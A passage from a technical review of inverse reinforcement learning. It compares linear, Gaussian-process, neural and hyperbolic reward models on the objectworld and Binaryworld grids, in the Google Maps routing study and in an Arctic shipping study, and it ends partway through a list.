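LEARCH has the same two nested loops as maximum entropy IRL, but its inner loop is simpler. It needs only the minimum-cost path for each demonstration, which a fast search such as A* can find. The linear margin method can replace the loop with a single quadratic program, but the number of constraints grows with the number of cells and moves. A 60 km² map with 60 cm cells and eight moves per cell would need about 1.3 billion constraints for each demonstration.

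Training still takes many planner calls, especially with onboard sensors. Crusher's view changed as it moved, so Silver and colleagues divided each drive into time steps and treated each step as a separate example. With 1,000 steps and 200 rounds, training needs 200,000 planner calls. LEARCH, as used on Crusher, therefore could not have updated the costs while the expert was driving.

Ratliff and colleagues analysed an online form of the linear margin method in their 2006 paper. The learner receives a map, plans a path, sees the correct path and makes one update before the next map arrives. The total loss over n maps grows only about as fast as √(n log n) if some fixed set of weights satisfies every margin and the designer knows n and the size of those weights in advance. The average loss per map therefore falls towards zero. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the maps, but it applies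 only to linear costs, and each update requires a complete demonstrated path.

### When the expert's path is not the cheapest

Ratliff and colleagues presented maximum margin planning as less demanding than feature matching, because it is meant to reproduce the expert's behaviour without assuming that the expert is maximising a reward. But the method still needs a cost function that gives the demonstrated path the lowest cost, or nearly the lowest, and people often draw paths that are a few per cent too long.

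Suppose an expert takes 12 cells to go around an obstacle on uniform grass when 10 would do. Every cell has the same features, so each round produces 10 marks to raise the cost of grass and 12 to lower it. The cost keeps falling, but the longer path never has the lowest cost, and the low cost of grass interferes with learning from the other demonstrations. LEARCH rescales the marks so that the two groups have equal total weight and cancel in this case. Silver and colleagues found that rescaling made little difference on simulated paths, which were optimal by design, but a significant difference on paths drawn by people.

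Smaller errors needed another remedy. If an expert drives slightly too close to some trees, LEARCH learns to assign trees a low cost. Silver and colleagues therefore replaced each demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one example this tripled the average cost of trees. The corridor makes J non-convex even in the costs, and if it is too wide it smooths away useful detail. Silver and colleagues also discarded time steps that didn't fit the rest of a drive, such as those in which the driver headed into a dead end that was not yet visible. Such repairs are less necessary with the maximum entropy model, because it already allows for inconsistent experts.

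### What replaced boosting

The Crusher trials showed that a learned cost map could guide a full-sized vehicle for hundreds of kilometres and perform as well as one tuned by hand over years. They were weaker evidence that costs need to be highly nonlinear, since an exponential and a few regression trees were enough. Later researchers replaced the boosted regressors with Gaussian processes and neural networks, usually within probabilistic models such as maximum entropy IRL. The margin method is a special case of the algorithm in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*.

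Off-road robots still learn from driven paths. *TravSUITE* (2026), which cites LEARCH, combines terrain estimation with a form of IRL that accounts for uncertainty. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses 1,130 km of recorded GPS tracks to learn cost maps from overhead data. In field tests on a wheeled robot, its routes were within 5.5% of the length of a human driver's. It treats driven ground as good and the rest as unlabelled, whereas LEARCH plans a path to find ground that should cost more.

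With LEARCH, as with most IRL methods, the preferences are fixed once training ends. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) lets an operator change them, even in the middle of a mission. The operator clicks on pairs of terrain patches in an image and indicates how strongly to prefer one over the other, and the model adjusts the cost map to match.

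## Objectworld: a reward that is not linear in its features

The Crusher trials could not show how nonlinear a reward needs to be, because nobody knew the experts' true costs. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) removed that uncertainty in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* by designing both the task and its reward. Their objectworld test is a simulated grid whose reward cannot be written as a weighted sum of the supplied features. Other researchers have since used it to compare several kinds of nonlinear reward.

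Objects lie at random on a grid, usually of 32 by 32 cells, and each object has an inner and an outer colour. At every step the learner moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction instead. The reward depends on two of the outer colours:

- It is positive within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2.
- It is negative within 3 cells of colour 1 but not within 2 cells of colour 2.
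- It is zero everywhere else.

The inner colours and any further outer colours are distractors with no effect on the reward. The features are the distances from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, so a test with two colours has four features. A discrete version turns each distance into 32 yes/no features, such as "less than 5 cells from outer colour 1", for a total of 128.

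### Expected value difference

Because the true reward is known, researchers can measure how much of it a learner loses. The usual score is the expected value difference:

EVD = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π*] − E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π̂]

Here r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for the true reward, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned one. A score of zero means that π̂ does as well as π* under the true reward. The score depends only on behaviour, so doubling every value in the learned reward would not change it.

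Levine and colleagues calculated the score on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects rearranged. A learner may do well on the training grid with a reward based on the wrong features if those features happen to coincide there with the right ones, but rearranging the objects removes that coincidence.

### Why a weighted sum fails

Let a be 1 in cells near colour 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let b be 1 in cells near colour 2 and 0 elsewhere. The table compares the true reward with the best weighted sum of a and b plus a constant.

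| Cell | True reward | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Near neither colour | 0 | −0.5 |
| Near colour 1 only | −1 | −0.5 |
| Near colour 2 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Near both colours | +1 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum is −0.5 + b, which has no term for colour 1. Moving near colour 1 lowers the true reward by 1 when colour 2 is far away and raises it by 1 when colour 2 is close. A weighted sum has to give colour 1 the same effect in both cases, and the best compromise is a weight of zero.

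No other weights do better. The reward near both colours, minus the rewards near each colour alone, plus the reward near neither, is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2 for the true reward and 0 for any weighted sum. The absolute errors in the four cells therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

Under the weighted sum, a planner gains nothing by choosing a cell near both colours over a cell near colour 2 alone. With γ = 0.9 and reliable moves, staying forever in the first kind of cell is worth 10 under the true reward, and staying in the second is worth 0. For an error of 0.5, Syed and Schapire's bound also allows an extra loss of 10.

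The product ab is 1 only near both colours, and adding it as a feature repairs the reward exactly:

r = −a + 2ab

Finding the right product is harder when the designer doesn't know which features interact. The two-colour test has 128 yes/no features, which form 8,128 pairs. With 12 colours, there are 768 features and 294,528 pairs. Researchers have tried to find such combinations by building logical rules, comparing states with one another, and training neural networks.

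### Building logical conjunctions

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already developed a method called FIRL that builds features from logical conjunctions, such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2". The designer supplies a large set of simple yes/no features for FIRL to combine.

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and stays as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. This is a quadratic program.
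2. Fit a regression tree to those rewards, using the simple features to split the states into groups.
3. Prune the tree as far as possible without fitting the rewards much worse.
4. Make each remaining group a new feature, and return to step 1.

A tree with two splits is enough for objectworld. The first split separates cells near colour 1 from the rest, and the second divides the cells near colour 1 according to colour 2. The three groups have rewards of 0, −1 and +1. The final reward is linear in the new features, so people can read it as a short list of rules.

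In their 2010 work, Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated motorway against the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Ratliff and colleagues. In one task the expert drove fast except near police cars, so the right speed depended on a conjunction of features. Many of the supplied features were irrelevant.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
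|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| MMPBoost | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.06 |
| Linear margin method | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random policy | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.05 |

FIRL predicted only slightly more actions correctly than the linear margin method, but its policy drove at the expert's speed while the margin method's policy drove slowly. MMPBoost did no better than the linear method it extends, although it can build nonlinear features such as conjunctions. Levine and colleagues attributed this to the irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot discard. When they started it from a single relevant speed feature, its policy drove fast but often sped past police cars.

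FIRL can represent the Objectworld reward exactly, yet it did worse than a Gaussian process in the 2011 experiments. The demonstrations included mistakes, and FIRL assumes that every demonstrated action is optimal. It therefore added rules to explain the mistakes, and these rules didn't generalize to new grids.

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the conjunctions but inferred them with a probabilistic model. According to Arora and Doshi, this method builds more concise features than FIRL. It also performed about as well as the Gaussian process on objectworld, which suggests that FIRL's trouble came from its treatment of mistakes rather than its use of conjunctions.

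A reward built from conjunctions is constant within each group of states and jumps between groups, so representing a smoothly changing reward takes many groups. The designer also has to supply suitable yes/no features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) avoids this requirement by choosing a small number of nonlinear functions of the state, using only the states in the expert's paths.

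### A Gaussian process reward

Levine and colleagues' 2011 method, GPIRL, represents the reward with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which states with similar features probably have similar rewards. A kernel function measures the similarity of two states with feature lists x and x′:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

β sets the overall size of the rewards, and λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. If two cells differ by 2 in their distance from colour 1 and are otherwise identical, a relevance weight of 1 on that distance gives their rewards a correlation of e⁻², or about 0.14, so the rewards can differ widely. A weight of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.98, so the distance hardly matters. Training shrinks the weights of distractors towards zero.

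The kernel can represent conjunctions of features without having each one specified. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so two cells count as similar only if they are close on every relevant feature. The process can therefore assign +1 to cells near both colours without raising the reward of cells near colour 2 alone.

In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the program sees noisy values of the function it has to learn. In IRL it sees only actions, so GPIRL treats the rewards themselves as unknowns. It assigns a reward to each of a limited set of feature lists, called inducing points, and fills in the rest by interpolation:

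r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

The vector u contains the rewards at the inducing points, K_uu the similarities among those points, and K_ru the similarities between all states and those points. Training chooses u and the kernel parameters θ to maximise

log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ)

where D is the set of demonstrations. The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which allows for mistakes. The second favours simple rewards and, apart from a constant, equals

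−½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(θ)

Its first part penalises very different rewards in similar states, and its second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. The prior P(θ) favours small relevance weights but also guards against a degenerate solution in which the total grows without limit as the rewards and relevance weights shrink to zero together.

Interpolation requires inverting K_uu, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n inducing points, and training repeats the inversion after every update. On a 32 by 32 grid, each inversion would take about a billion operations if all 1,024 cells were inducing points, but only about two million with 128. Levine and colleagues therefore used the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones as inducing points. The likelihood is also generally not convex.

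For continuous distances, they also used a kernel that stretches each feature around a learned threshold. The reward can then change sharply at one distance and stay nearly flat elsewhere, as it does in objectworld. Restarting training from several random points helped find good thresholds.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Each demonstration was 8 steps long, so 16 of them contained only 128 actions on a grid of 1,024 cells. In a separate test with 32 demonstrations, GPIRL continued to perform well as the number of colours rose to 12. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more demonstrations and with a prior that favours few features, but GPIRL still performed better. The linear method did even worse with continuous distances, because a weighted sum cannot express the thresholds or the conjunction.

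Levine and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated motorway, where the target policy was to drive as fast as possible but to stay within twice the speed of traffic when near police. With yes/no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than earlier methods on the training road but much better on new roads. The other methods had learned rewards that fitted the training road but did not capture the rule behind the driving.

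### Training a neural network through the planner

A neural network can also represent the conjunction. A common type of hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough for the worked example:

r = −max(0, a) + 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

The second unit outputs 1 only when a and b are both 1, so it computes the missing product feature. Training can find the weights, so the designer doesn't need to specify this feature.

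Wulfmeier and colleagues trained such networks with the maximum entropy gradient. The error signal for backpropagation at each cell is the expert's average number of visits minus the current policy's. If the expert visits a cell three times on average and the policy once, the error is +2, and the update raises the reward there and in cells with similar features. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

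Their network had two hidden layers, and they tested it on 32 by 32 objectworlds with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. The Gaussian process was better with few demonstrations, but the network caught up as the number grew. The network also overfitted slightly more when there were many distractors. The Gaussian process assumes that similar cells have similar rewards, whereas the network has to learn more of that structure from data.

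In return, the trained network takes the same time to calculate a reward no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. A Gaussian process takes longer as the number of inducing points grows, and a complicated reward needs more of them. Both methods still need the inner loop.

#### Binaryworld

Objectworld suits a method based on similarity. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, pointed out that Objectworld's rewards form separate clusters when plotted against the distances to the two relevant colours. A few well-placed inducing points can cover those clusters.

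Wulfmeier and colleagues built a second test, Binaryworld, without this property. Every cell is red or blue, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore turn a positive reward into a negative one, and two blocks with no blue cell in common can have the same reward.

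The network did best on this test. The Gaussian process made its reward map too smooth and gave inaccurate rewards for blocks that it hadn't seen. Choi and Kim's conjunctions also did poorly, because a separate rule for each pattern would mean up to 2⁹, or 512, rules. A network can add up the blue cells and respond to the total n. Four hidden units are enough:

r = max(0, n−3) − 3 max(0, n−4) + 3 max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6)

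The reward is +1 for four blue cells, −1 for five and 0 for any other number. As in objectworld, the model learns features that the designer left out, here "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue".

Jin and colleagues improved the Gaussian process by stacking a second one beneath it, which transforms the features before the reward model compares states. In Binaryworld, this transformation grouped blocks with the same reward. The stacked version did much better than the single process on new grids, which suggests that the single process was weak because of how it measured similarity.

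Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a version without the prepared features. They gave a deeper network only the objects or colours in each cell and let convolutional filters, which combine information from neighbouring cells, learn the spatial features. This version needed more demonstrations but approached the performance of the original. It could not have outperformed the original, because the prepared features in both tests contain exactly the information used to calculate the reward.

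### Distance in hyperbolic space

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get interactions between features without a large network. They learn a single ideal point θ, with one coordinate per feature, and the reward falls with distance from it:

R(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²

With ordinary straight-line distance, the squared distance is a sum of one term per feature, so there are no interactions. Rusu and colleagues therefore measure distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. They give each list of features an extra coordinate, φ₀ = √(1 + ‖φ‖²), and do the same for θ. The distance is then

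d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ)

The extra coordinate depends on all the features together, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. For example, if the ideal point is (1, 1), the reward is about −0.66 at (0, 0), −0.42 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (1, 1). Combining the four values as in the objectworld example gives 0 + 0.42 + 0.42 − 0.66 = 0.18, whereas an additive reward would give 0. Increasing the curvature of the space changes the size of the interaction, and the researchers treat the curvature as a setting to choose.

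Rusu and colleagues compared two hyperbolic rewards with the straight-line version, linear maximum entropy IRL and a neural network. On 32 by 32 objectworlds with 50 objects, both hyperbolic rewards had a lower expected value difference than the other methods, on both the training grids and new ones. The one with a curvature of −4 did best as the number of demonstrations increased. Both also outperformed the other methods as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50. But the comparison left out the Gaussian process, which had been the strongest method on this test with few demonstrations.

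The hyperbolic reward cannot reproduce objectworld's true reward for any θ. It has a single peak, so a cell whose features lie halfway between those of two other cells never gets a lower reward than both. In objectworld, a cell 1 step from each colour earns a positive reward and a cell 5 steps from each earns zero, but a cell 3 steps from each earns a negative reward. The method's good scores therefore cannot be explained by its reward having the right form. A model with few parameters may overfit less, and its policy can be good even if its reward is wrong in many places.

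The training procedure is also approximate. The researchers left out the exact gradient's factor of 1/sinh(d), which becomes tiny for states far from θ. Omitting it makes the contribution of a state at distance 5 about 74 times larger. The results therefore come from a modified training rule and may differ from those of the most likely hyperbolic reward.

#### Visitors in a museum

Rusu and colleagues then used recordings of people walking through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two position coordinates. They used 18 of the 26 paths for training, 4 for choosing settings and 4 for testing. They measured how far simulated walks were from the real ones, both on average and at the final point.

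The hyperbolic reward with a curvature of −4 had the lowest error on both measures. It has 15 parameters, as do the linear and straight-line rewards, while the neural network has 1,601. With 18 training paths, a small model has an obvious advantage over a network that large. Four test paths are too few for a reliable ranking, since one unusual visitor could change it.

The researchers also looked at which exhibits interact in the learned reward. For each of the 78 pairs, they compared the fitted interaction with how strongly visitors' closest approaches to the two exhibits were correlated. These two quantities had a correlation of 0.52 for the hyperbolic reward and 0.21 for the neural network. Because the same 13 exhibits appear in all the pairs, they tested significance by shuffling the exhibit labels, and the hyperbolic result remained significant (p = 0.003). Allowing for the physical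 distance between exhibits made little difference.

This is some evidence that the fitted interactions reflect real behaviour, but it doesn't establish that visitors value combinations of exhibits. The reward describes the benefit of standing at certain distances from two exhibits at once, while the behavioural measure also counts people who approach them at different times. The model also can't set the 78 interactions independently, because all of them come from the same 15 numbers. Linear and straight-line rewards have no interactions by construction, so they could not have matched the visitors' behaviour on this measure.

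### From the grid to real tasks

Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen their experiments to be hard for linear methods. They expected maximum entropy IRL to perform about as well as GPIRL when good features are available. Objectworld therefore shows how much value a linear learner loses when its features omit an important interaction, but not how often real tasks contain such interactions or how often a designer would overlook them.

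Even the human demonstrations on the simulated motorway don't settle this. GPIRL coped with the drivers' mistakes, but the researchers had decided what the drivers should aim for. The rule about police cars is a plausible example of a preference that depends on two conditions at once, but demonstrations by people told to follow such a rule can't show whether their own driving has the same structure.

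Choi and Kim came closer to a real test by using learned conjunctions to predict taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records. No true reward exists for such data, so researchers have to judge a model by how well it predicts journeys it hasn't seen. Arora and Doshi note that the field lacks a standard set of test problems. A single grid is a poor substitute, since the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations than the network on objectworld but more on Binaryworld.

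The linear methods in these grid experiments received only the original features. A more informative comparison would also include a linear reward with products of pairs of features. If that reward did as well as the nonlinear methods on unseen behaviour, the designer could keep a convex loss and a reward that is easy to inspect. Otherwise, the task would probably involve something like Binaryworld's count, which no small set of pairwise products can express.

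## Google Maps: linear, neural and per-road rewards compared

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares reward forms on a real road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next segment. One of the paper's linear rewards has a separate feature for every turn, which gives it far more features than the rewards in the grid tests.

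The demonstrations are anonymised trips that people made over two weeks with Google Maps navigation switched on. Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. They trained on about 110 million trips and kept 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 segments. A smaller set of trips covers two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds.

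Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the main score is accuracy. This is the share of unseen trips for which the route with the highest learned reward matches the driver's route exactly.

### Four forms of reward

The features of each turn include the predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. The researchers compared four ways of turning them into a reward:

- The linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, with 3,900 weights worldwide.
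- The neural reward passes the features through a network with two hidden layers of 18 units. It has 144,000 parameters worldwide.
- The sparse linear reward has one weight for every permitted turn from one segment to another, 360 million in all. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero.
- The combined reward adds the neural and sparse linear rewards together.

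Syed and colleagues warn that with one feature per state-action pair, the learner has almost no prior information. This warning applies less here because training starts from a hand-tuned cost, the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The per-turn weights start at zero, so each one corrects the cost of one turn. The data are also plentiful. At about 100 segments per trip, 110 million trips give roughly 30 observations per weight on average, although busy roads have far more than quiet ones.

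### Receding horizon inverse planning

Barnes and colleagues developed receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) as a compromise between maximum entropy IRL, which considers every route, and maximum margin planning, which is faster but handles inconsistent drivers poorly. RHIP considers all the alternatives for the first H steps and only the best route after that.

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, to find v⁽⁰⁾(s), the total reward of the best route from each segment s to the destination.
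2. Update these values H times, for h = 1 to H, where s′ is the segment that turn a leads to:

   Q⁽ʰ⁾(s, a) = r(s, a) + v⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(s′)

   v⁽ʰ⁾(s) = log Σₐ exp Q⁽ʰ⁾(s, a)

3. Give each turn a probability proportional to exp Q⁽ᴴ⁾(s, a).
4. From every segment on the driver's route, follow these probabilities for H steps and then take the best route to the destination. Record the expected use of each turn.
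5. Repeat step 4 with the driver's actual turn as the first step.
6. Raise the reward of turns that are more common in step 5 than in step 4, and lower the reward of those that are less common.

Three older methods are special cases of RHIP. With H = 0, RHIP becomes maximum margin planning if the reward includes the margin. With H = 1, it becomes Bayesian IRL, which bases the probability of each action on the best route after it. With H = ∞, it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

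Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, shows the effect of H. If that stretch is one segment long, H = 0 selects only one route. H = 1 gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. H = 2 gives each route a third because it also includes the second junction. If the shared stretch were 20 segments long, H = 10 would still give the 50–25–25 split.

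A horizon of H = 10, which covers about a kilometre on an average drive, gave the highest accuracy in the experiments and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives in detail and approximating the rest of the trip. The accuracy results are consistent with this but weak evidence for it, because the advantage over the older probabilistic methods was small.

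A finite horizon also avoids the infinite losses that can occur in maximum entropy IRL on networks with loops. However, with a linear reward, the loss is guaranteed to be convex only at H = 0 and H = ∞. For other values of H, it includes the differences v⁽ᴴ⁾ − v⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾ along the driver's route, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex.

### Making the road network manageable

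Members of the same team had earlier tried to avoid planning over all routes. *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hartert, Barnes and Abueg, 2021) proposed learning from a small set of alternatives. A routing engine suggests several routes for each trip, the learner adjusts the engine's scoring to favour those closest to the driver's, and the adjusted engine then suggests new ones. The repetition matters because the method can't learn whether drivers avoid tolls if none of the alternatives includes a toll road. Barnes and colleagues later rejected a simpler version that chooses among about five fixed suggestions from Google Maps, because the driver's route was often not one of them. They made planning over the full network practical in three other ways.

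#### Better starting values

Maximum entropy IRL normally starts with an exponentiated value of 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. Information then spreads back by one segment per update, so distant segments need many updates. Barnes and colleagues instead start each segment at the exponentiated reward of its best route to the destination, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. If a segment has two routes with rewards of −3 and −4, the correct exponentiated value is e⁻³ + e⁻⁴, or about 0.068. Their method starts at e⁻³, or about 0.050, rather than 0, and reaches the same final answer in fewer updates.

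They also tried replacing the repeated updates with Arnoldi iteration, a more advanced way to solve the same equations. It was accurate near the destination but failed further away, where the exponentiated values are tiny. The probabilities at a junction depend on the ratios between these values, so even very small absolute errors can make the probabilities badly wrong.

#### A separate model for each region

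In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), the researchers divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each and assigned every trip to one region. The models can train in parallel and learn local preferences, but they were less accurate when tested outside their own regions. Each region must contain all the reasonable routes for its trips, which, according to the paper, rules out regions smaller than a metropolitan area.

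#### Graph compression

The program stores the network as a table with one row per segment and enough columns for the segment with the most exits. Most segments have few exits, so much of the table is empty. Splitting a segment with many exits into several with fewer removes columns without changing the answer. Merging a segment that has only one exit with the next segment removes rows.

Merging adds up the features of the two segments. This is exact for a linear reward, because

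w·(φ₁ + φ₂) = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂

but a nonlinear reward generally changes. Suppose a neural network penalises only the part of an unpaved segment beyond 100 metres. Two 80-metre segments have no penalty separately, but after merging they become one 160-metre segment with a penalty for 60 metres.

In a test region, the combination of splitting and merging reduced the number of segments from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times as fast. Accuracy was 45.4% before compression and 45.5% after, so the approximation did little harm there, though it could do more harm with a more strongly nonlinear reward.

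### Which reward predicts routes best?

Training the worldwide model took too long for the researchers to repeat it with every type of reward, so they compared the types in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila, Cologne and Orlando. The table gives the percentage of drives that each type matched exactly. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.34% of drives, and the hand-tuned cost function matched 42.74%.

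| Training method | Linear | Neural | Sparse linear | Neural + sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARCH | 42.44 | 42.41 | 48.53 | 46.82 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.24 | 46.17 | 49.00 | 49.88 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.21 | 45.44 | 49.22 | 50.07 |
| RHIP | 45.52 | 46.26 | 49.26 | 50.30 |

With RHIP, learning the weights of a linear reward improves on the hand-tuned cost by 2.78 percentage points. Adding per-turn weights gains a further 3.74 points, while adding a neural network instead gains only 0.74. Using both gains 1.04 points over per-turn weights without the network, so the network seems to capture something that those weights do not.

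The choice of reward matters more than the choice among the three probabilistic methods, which differ by less than one point for any given reward. RHIP's lead over the next-best method is 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122), so neither is significant at the 5% level. The gap between the linear and neural rewards is too large to be sampling noise, because the validation set has 360,000 trips. However, these calculations don't account for variation between training runs.

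The small gain from the neural network does not prove that drivers' preferences are nearly linear. The network has only 18 units per layer, and it is compared against features that engineers had already designed for routing. It is also trained on the merged segments, where its rewards are approximate. A larger network might do better. Even so, the comparison shows that a linear reward with enough features can beat a nonlinear reward with fewer.

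### Why is the sparse reward's likelihood so poor?

The sparse linear reward does much worse on another measure, the negative log-likelihood of the driver's route. The next table gives the RHIP results for each form of reward. Overlap is the number of road segments that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Reward | Overlap (drives) | Negative log-likelihood (drives, lower is better) | Accuracy (two-wheelers) |
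|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.697 | 3.93 | 49.43% |
| Neural | 0.696 | 3.59 | 50.00% |
| Sparse linear | 0.710 | 26.75 | 54.08% |
| Neural + sparse linear | 0.709 | 2.88 | 55.64% |

Accuracy depends only on which route has the highest reward, while likelihood also depends on how far apart the rewards are. For example, suppose two routes have rewards of −10 and −12, and three quarters of drivers take the first. The model predicts the right route 75% of the time, with an average loss of about 0.6. If every reward is ten times larger, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same, but the model gives the second route almost no probability and the average loss rises to about 5.

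Barnes and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the sparse reward's poor scale is a likely cause. In the linear and neural rewards, changing a few weights can rescale the hand-tuned cost everywhere. In the sparse reward, this would require changing millions of weights, which the penalty discourages. The loss is nearly the same with Bayesian IRL (about 26.8) and maximum entropy IRL (about 26.7), which suggests that the reward is responsible rather than the planner. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation, because the combined reward also has a weight for every turn and has the best likelihood of the four.

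The researchers tried three values of a temperature setting that rescales all the rewards at once, which is some evidence that the problem is not simply one of scale, though the best value may lie outside the range they tried. Multiplying the sparse reward by a single constant, fitted to separate trips, would test this directly. Whether scale is the problem matters little for recommending one route, but it would matter to a planner estimating how traffic divides among several.

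### Corrections for individual roads

Some of the sparse reward's gain comes from correcting mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, a road was marked as private property in Google's data because of a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour along a narrow road. Drivers used the gated road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the sparse reward learned a large positive correction for that road. In Spokane, the map showed a blocked stretch of road as drivable, and the reward learned a large penalty there.

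No function of the recorded features can reliably fix such errors. If two roads have identical features but only one has a gate that is always open, a linear reward and a neural network must both give them the same reward, while a separate weight for each road can distinguish them. The researchers found these examples by looking for the largest corrections, so the examples don't show how much of the overall gain comes from correcting map errors and how much from learning real preferences, such as for scenic roads.

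The per-turn weights can't transfer to new roads, which have no weights of their own and get their reward only from the rest of the model. A sparse reward trained in one city is therefore no use in another. Linear and neural rewards can score any road with the same features, although they are less accurate outside the regions where they were trained. All four forms carry over to new destinations, because the reward for a turn does not depend on where the driver is going.

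### The worldwide model

Barnes and colleagues then trained the combined reward on the worldwide driving network. It matched 49.58% of drives exactly, compared with 42.83% for the hand-tuned cost, which they report as a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto. For two-wheelers they report a gain of 24.1% over the hand-tuned cost, but this covers only some regions because Google lacked two-wheeler data for the rest.

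The trips may not show what drivers would have chosen by themselves, because all of them were using Google Maps navigation. A driver may follow a suggested route out of convenience, and the learner will then treat the suggestion as a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists this kind of influence among the reasons a learned reward may fail to transfer. The influence probably also makes the hand-tuned cost look better in the comparison, if that cost helped produce the suggestions. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with Maps users, but gives no figures.

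Tran and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, still use this work as their example of industrial-scale IRL for routing. Google has since published routing research with a different aim. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities that diverted a small share of drivers to spread traffic. Average speeds on the congested roads rose by 2%. A reward learned from individual trips would not necessarily favour such diversions, because it represents each driver's preferences and not the delay the driver causes others.

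### Training cost and serving speed

Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 17 months on a single graphics processor. Answering a route request takes far less computation, because Google calculates the reward of every turn once after training and stores the results. It can also compute shortcuts through the network in advance. When a user asks for a route, an ordinary graph search finds the path with the highest total reward.

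The search uses one stored number per turn, so a neural reward is no slower to serve than a linear one. A learned policy would be much harder to serve, because the program would have to evaluate it at every step of every route. A policy would also have to account for the destination, so a simple table would need one number for every combination of turn and destination, up to 200 million times as many as for a reward.

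Storing the rewards works because they stay fixed between calculations. Barnes and colleagues used travel times predicted from historical traffic. If the rewards depended on live traffic, Google would have to recalculate the affected ones as conditions changed. Any of the four forms would allow this, since it requires no new training. Learning from a driver's latest choices, however, would require changing the weights. If someone starts locking the Nottingham gate, the road keeps its favourable correction until the next training run.

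## Ships in the Arctic: what a richer reward gains and loses

On Google Maps, a small neural network improved on a linear reward by less than one percentage point. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, an August 2026 study of ships in the Canadian Arctic, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues found a much larger gain, but the neural rewards also led to unreasonably long routes. They were testing whether each ship needs its own reward, based on preferences that the data don't record. Their control also measures what a neural reward contributes without those preferences.

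### Voyages, features and models

The demonstrations are 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers between July and October in the years 2016 to 2024. The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 km wide. At every step, a ship either stays in its cell or moves to one of up to six neighbours, and the voyage ends when it reaches its destination. Of the 20 features, five describe wind, waves, ice and temperature, six describe the ship's position and the direction of its destination, and nine describe the ship itself. The 41 test ships do not appear in the training data.

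The study compares three main models:

- The baseline is a linear reward shared by all ships, fitted with a form of maximum entropy IRL.
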